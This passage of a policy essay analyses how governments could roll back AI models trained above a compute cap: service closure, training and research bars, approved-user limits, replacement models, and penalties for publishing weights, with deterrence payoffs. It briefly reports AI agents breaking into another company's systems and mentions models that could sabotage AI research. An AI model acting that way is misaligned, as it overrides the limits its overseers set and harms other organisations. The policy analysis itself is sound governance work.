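Closure may remove less than 6, because the developer can sell a smaller model that it trained on the large one's answers (distillation). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an argument by Pistillo and Villalobos that a developer could train a "teacher" above the threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a marketable model below the threshold. To prevent this, the cap could count the teacher's training towards the smaller model's total. Inspectors would then need to know where the smaller model's training data came from.

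### Stopping further training

A bar on further training leaves users with the service they already have. Hospitals and other users don't depend on improvements that haven't been made yet, so few people besides the developer and its investors would lobby against the bar. The government would probably still be willing to impose it when the time came.

The bar might be a major setback for the developer. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI made o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series by post-training the same base model, GPT-4o. Developers can also stop this work without closing the service. After its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release.

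*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Four limit computation, but only the MIRI draft prohibits post-training above a fixed amount. Even that limit would be hard to enforce against small projects. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that may go unmonitored, would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. Memory could still be an obstacle, since training a model takes much more of it than running one.

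A developer can also improve a product without changing the weights, for example by giving the model better tools or more time to work on each answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists using more compute to run a model among the ways to raise its abilities without adding to its training compute. And a complete ban would stop the developer from repairing dangerous flaws. If the government allowed repairs, the developer would have a reason to describe improvements as repairs.

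### Keeping the model out of AI research

Banning the developer from using the model in AI research takes nothing away from the public immediately. A government that imposed a cap to slow AI progress would have reason to enforce the ban even if it had never threatened to. It might hesitate if it feared falling behind another country, or if it hoped the same research would make AI safer.

Enforcement requires inspectors to know what the developer's chips are doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices on the network that record evidence of each task. The company would keep the evidence and give the inspector only fingerprints of it. The inspector could later demand a random sample and check it in a secure facility. Someone would still have to decide which tasks count as work that makes AI more capable. A programmer who asks the model to speed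 up some code could be improving a payroll system or the training of the next model. Dean and Larsen admit that such work is hard to define crisply. They think thorough auditing could limit the error in a company's reported computing use to about 6%, or 6,000 chips for a company with 100,000.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, suggested a temporary bar on using new models for AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for that purpose. The aim is to slow the process in which AI systems help build better ones, and to delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research.

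A nine-month wait before a new model can be used for research was not originally proposed as a rollback rule, and it would be a weak one. A developer that finished training in August, just before a September cap, could use the model for research from the following May. If the research gains would otherwise have come evenly over three years, the wait removes a quarter of them, or 0.75, and racing is still worth 6.25. The rule also gives developers a reason to hurry, because the nine months begin when training ends. A permanent bar on using pre-cap models for research would remove the full research gain of 3.

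Another of their options would make companies use perhaps 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research done in the open. The group's November plan develops the same idea. In the Dean and Larsen example above, research on AI capabilities gets about 70% less computing power, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself) by a year.

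This plan isn't a rollback rule either. If research gains fell in proportion to research chips, the owner of a pre-cap model would lose about 2.1 of its 3 in research gains, but it would have 2.7 times as many chips for serving customers. If that raised its sales from 6 to 8.1, racing would be as profitable as before. Sales might rise less, since every company would be shifting chips from research to customers and prices would fall. The extra customers would also make it harder to withdraw the model later.

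The November plan would probably reduce racing more before the cap than after it, because training a larger model counts as capabilities research. An oversized run that took twelve days on all of a company's chips would take two months on a fifth of them, so some developers would miss the deadline.

### Limiting who may use the model

The government could also let the developer serve only certain customers, as it did when Mythos 5 returned for approved American organisations. Suppose only hospitals and emergency services may keep using a pre-cap model, and they provide 1 of the 6 that the developer would have earned from sales. The measure then removes the other 5. The people who would suffer most from a sudden withdrawal keep the service, so they have little reason to campaign against the rule. Other industries would try to join the list, so the government should publish it before anyone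 has a model to protect.

A ban on new customers would be easier to impose, because nobody would lose the service. But it would give the developer a reason to sign up as many people as possible before the cap, perhaps by giving the model away. Announcing a maximum number of users in advance would avoid this.

Limiting what the model knows would do much less to discourage racing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses training a model to forget dangerous subjects, but finds current techniques insufficient. If these techniques improved, a model might lose its knowledge of biological weapons without most customers noticing. The public would be safer, but the developer would keep nearly all of what it gained by racing.

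| Form of rollback | Can it be done? | Would the government still want to? | Removes (of 9) | Racing pays if it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all weights | The order is easy, but hidden copies are hard to rule out | Least likely, because users lose the service and a mistake is permanent | 9 | −2 |
| Close the public service | Yes, within hours if the company hosts the model | Unlikely once many people depend on it | 6 | 1 |
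| Serve only approved users | Yes, with identity checks | More likely, because the neediest users keep access | 5 | 2 |
| Bar further training | Large runs can be stopped, small ones are harder to find | Likely, because users keep what they have | 3 | 4 |
| Bar use in AI research | Only with close auditing | Likely, unless it fears falling behind a rival state | 3 | 4 |
| Serve only approved users and bar research | Only with close auditing | Fairly likely | 8 | −1 |

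### Does a mild threat deter anyone?

One objection is that developers believe a mild threat only because it would hardly hurt them, so it can't deter them. This is true of most of the single measures in the example. The developer loses 3 from a research bar that is certain to be imposed, and an average of 4.5 from a full rollback with even odds of being carried out. The full rollback is therefore the stronger deterrent even though it is less believable, but neither threat is enough to deter the developer.

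But the objection holds only if whatever hurts the developer also hurts users. The government is reluctant to roll back models mainly because doing so harms users, so it should look for measures that hurt developers much more than the public. Suppose developers think there is a 70% chance of a full rollback. They then expect to lose 6.3 and race anyway. If they instead think there is a 90% chance of a partial rollback that limits the model to approved users and bars research, they expect to lose 7.2, so they don't race. The partial rollback would fail to deter them if they put its chance at 85%, so the government would have to make the threat convincing.

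A government that wanted to keep the service open to everyone would need to combine more measures. Barring both research and further training removes 6, and a levy of half the remaining sales removes another 1.5. The total of 7.5 leaves a racing developer 0.5 worse off if all three measures are certain. This combination works less well against two rivals, because if one raced, its model would still compete with the other's. The other would then rather lose 0.5 by joining the race than lose 1 by staying out.

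The result also depends on which uses make the model valuable. If research were worth 7.5 of the 9, a bar on research use would be enough by itself if it were certain to be enforced, and customers would lose nothing. This split may become more realistic as AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors. Inspectors would then have to detect the model's most valuable use, which is also the easiest for developers to hide.

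### Preparing users for a withdrawal

The government can also make a full rollback more believable by reducing what users lose. It could require a developer to keep a smaller, lawful model ready, as Anthropic had Opus 4.8 when it switched off Fable 5. The replacement would have to be within the cap, and hospitals would need to test their systems with it. If customers used only the smaller model for one day each month, they would find problems before the cap date. The government would also learn how bad a withdrawal would be, so exaggerated claims by the developer would be less persuasive.

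The replacement does not have to come from the same company, as long as customers can easily move to another. Contracts could guarantee that customers can leave without penalty and take their records and instructions with them in a usable form. The EU's Data Act already gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with at most two months' notice. But that right is of little use if the only comparable models are also above the cap.

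Notice periods help users, but if they run past the cap date, developers keep earning, as they would during any other delay to rollback. If the developer again earns 1 every three months, three months' notice raises the chance of rollback needed for deterrence from 78% to 88%. With six months' notice, a developer facing certain withdrawal would still break even.

The notice should therefore come before the cap. As soon as the government announces the cap, it could require every contract for an oversized model to state that the service ends on the cap date. Businesses would then know the risk, and many would choose another model or keep a second supplier. The developer would also earn less before the cap, so the rule would make racing less attractive in both periods.

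Limits on adoption would go further. The government could refuse to buy oversized models and could forbid hospitals and power companies from relying on one without a tested alternative. Barnett classifies society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, which is a good reason to prevent it early. These rules would be hardest to impose on a model that was clearly better than its competitors, which would also create the most dependence.

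Bank regulation shows that preparation may not be enough to make a threat credible. Since the 2008 financial crisis, large banks have had to prepare "living wills", which are plans for closing them without a rescue. Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. A government with a tested replacement for an AI model could likewise decide that withdrawing the model was too risky.

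### Publishing the weights

All these measures assume that the developer controls the weights. If the developer publishes them, no one can roll back every copy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Websites can remove the file, but people who have downloaded it can post it elsewhere. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model or trace misuse, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Licence terms are a poor substitute for control of the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

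A government could still reduce the use of a published model. Running the largest ones takes expensive servers and some expertise, so most people would use them through a cloud company, and the government could ban cloud companies from offering them. A ban would not stop a well-funded group with its own servers, which may be the group the government fears most.

A rollback threat may itself encourage publication. Suppose a developer that publishes its model can still earn 3 after the cap date by advising businesses that run it. Racing and then publishing pays

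1 + 3 − 3 = 1,

whatever the government does about rollback. A developer that had trained the model in the hope of an exemption might also change its mind. Keeping the weights private is worth 9(1 − p) to it after the cap date, which is less than 3 once p is above 67%. So a more credible threat makes publication more attractive. Publication might also lead the government to give up on rollback, because closing the developer's service achieves less if companies abroad offer the same model.

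A large enough expected liability for publishing could offset this gain. An expected liability above 1 would make it unprofitable to race with the intention of publishing. To stop a developer that had already paid for training from publishing, the expected liability would have to exceed 3, because a developer that doesn't publish loses the model and earns nothing more.

Liability for harm caused by a published model probably wouldn't reach that level. Victims would have to show which model somebody used and that its publication led to the harm. If a court would hold the developer responsible in only one case in ten, damages would have to exceed 30 for the expected cost to exceed 3, and the developer might not have that much money. European law also places liability mainly on parties other than the original developer. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the EU's revised Product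 Liability Directive makes companies that deploy modified models liable for defects, and liability rules don't address non-commercial misuse.

A fixed penalty for publishing an oversized model would be simpler, because the government would need to prove only that the developer had released the weights. Collecting the penalty would not take a service away from anyone, so the government would have less reason to back down than with rollback. The penalty would have to apply from the day the cap was announced, or developers could publish lawfully just before the cap took effect. It should also cover leaks, since a developer could otherwise leak the weights deliberately and blame a thief. A deposit would guarantee payment. In the United States, developers might argue that publishing weights is protected speech, as some courts have held for computer code.

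Such a law would let developers give outside researchers supervised access without handing over the weights, which *Beyond the Binary* suggests as part of a gradual release. But it would be difficult to enforce against foreign companies. If an American model were withdrawn, some of its users would move to a Chinese open model that might also be above the cap. Those users would lose less from the rollback, so the government would be more willing to carry it out, but the number of people using models above the cap might hardly fall.
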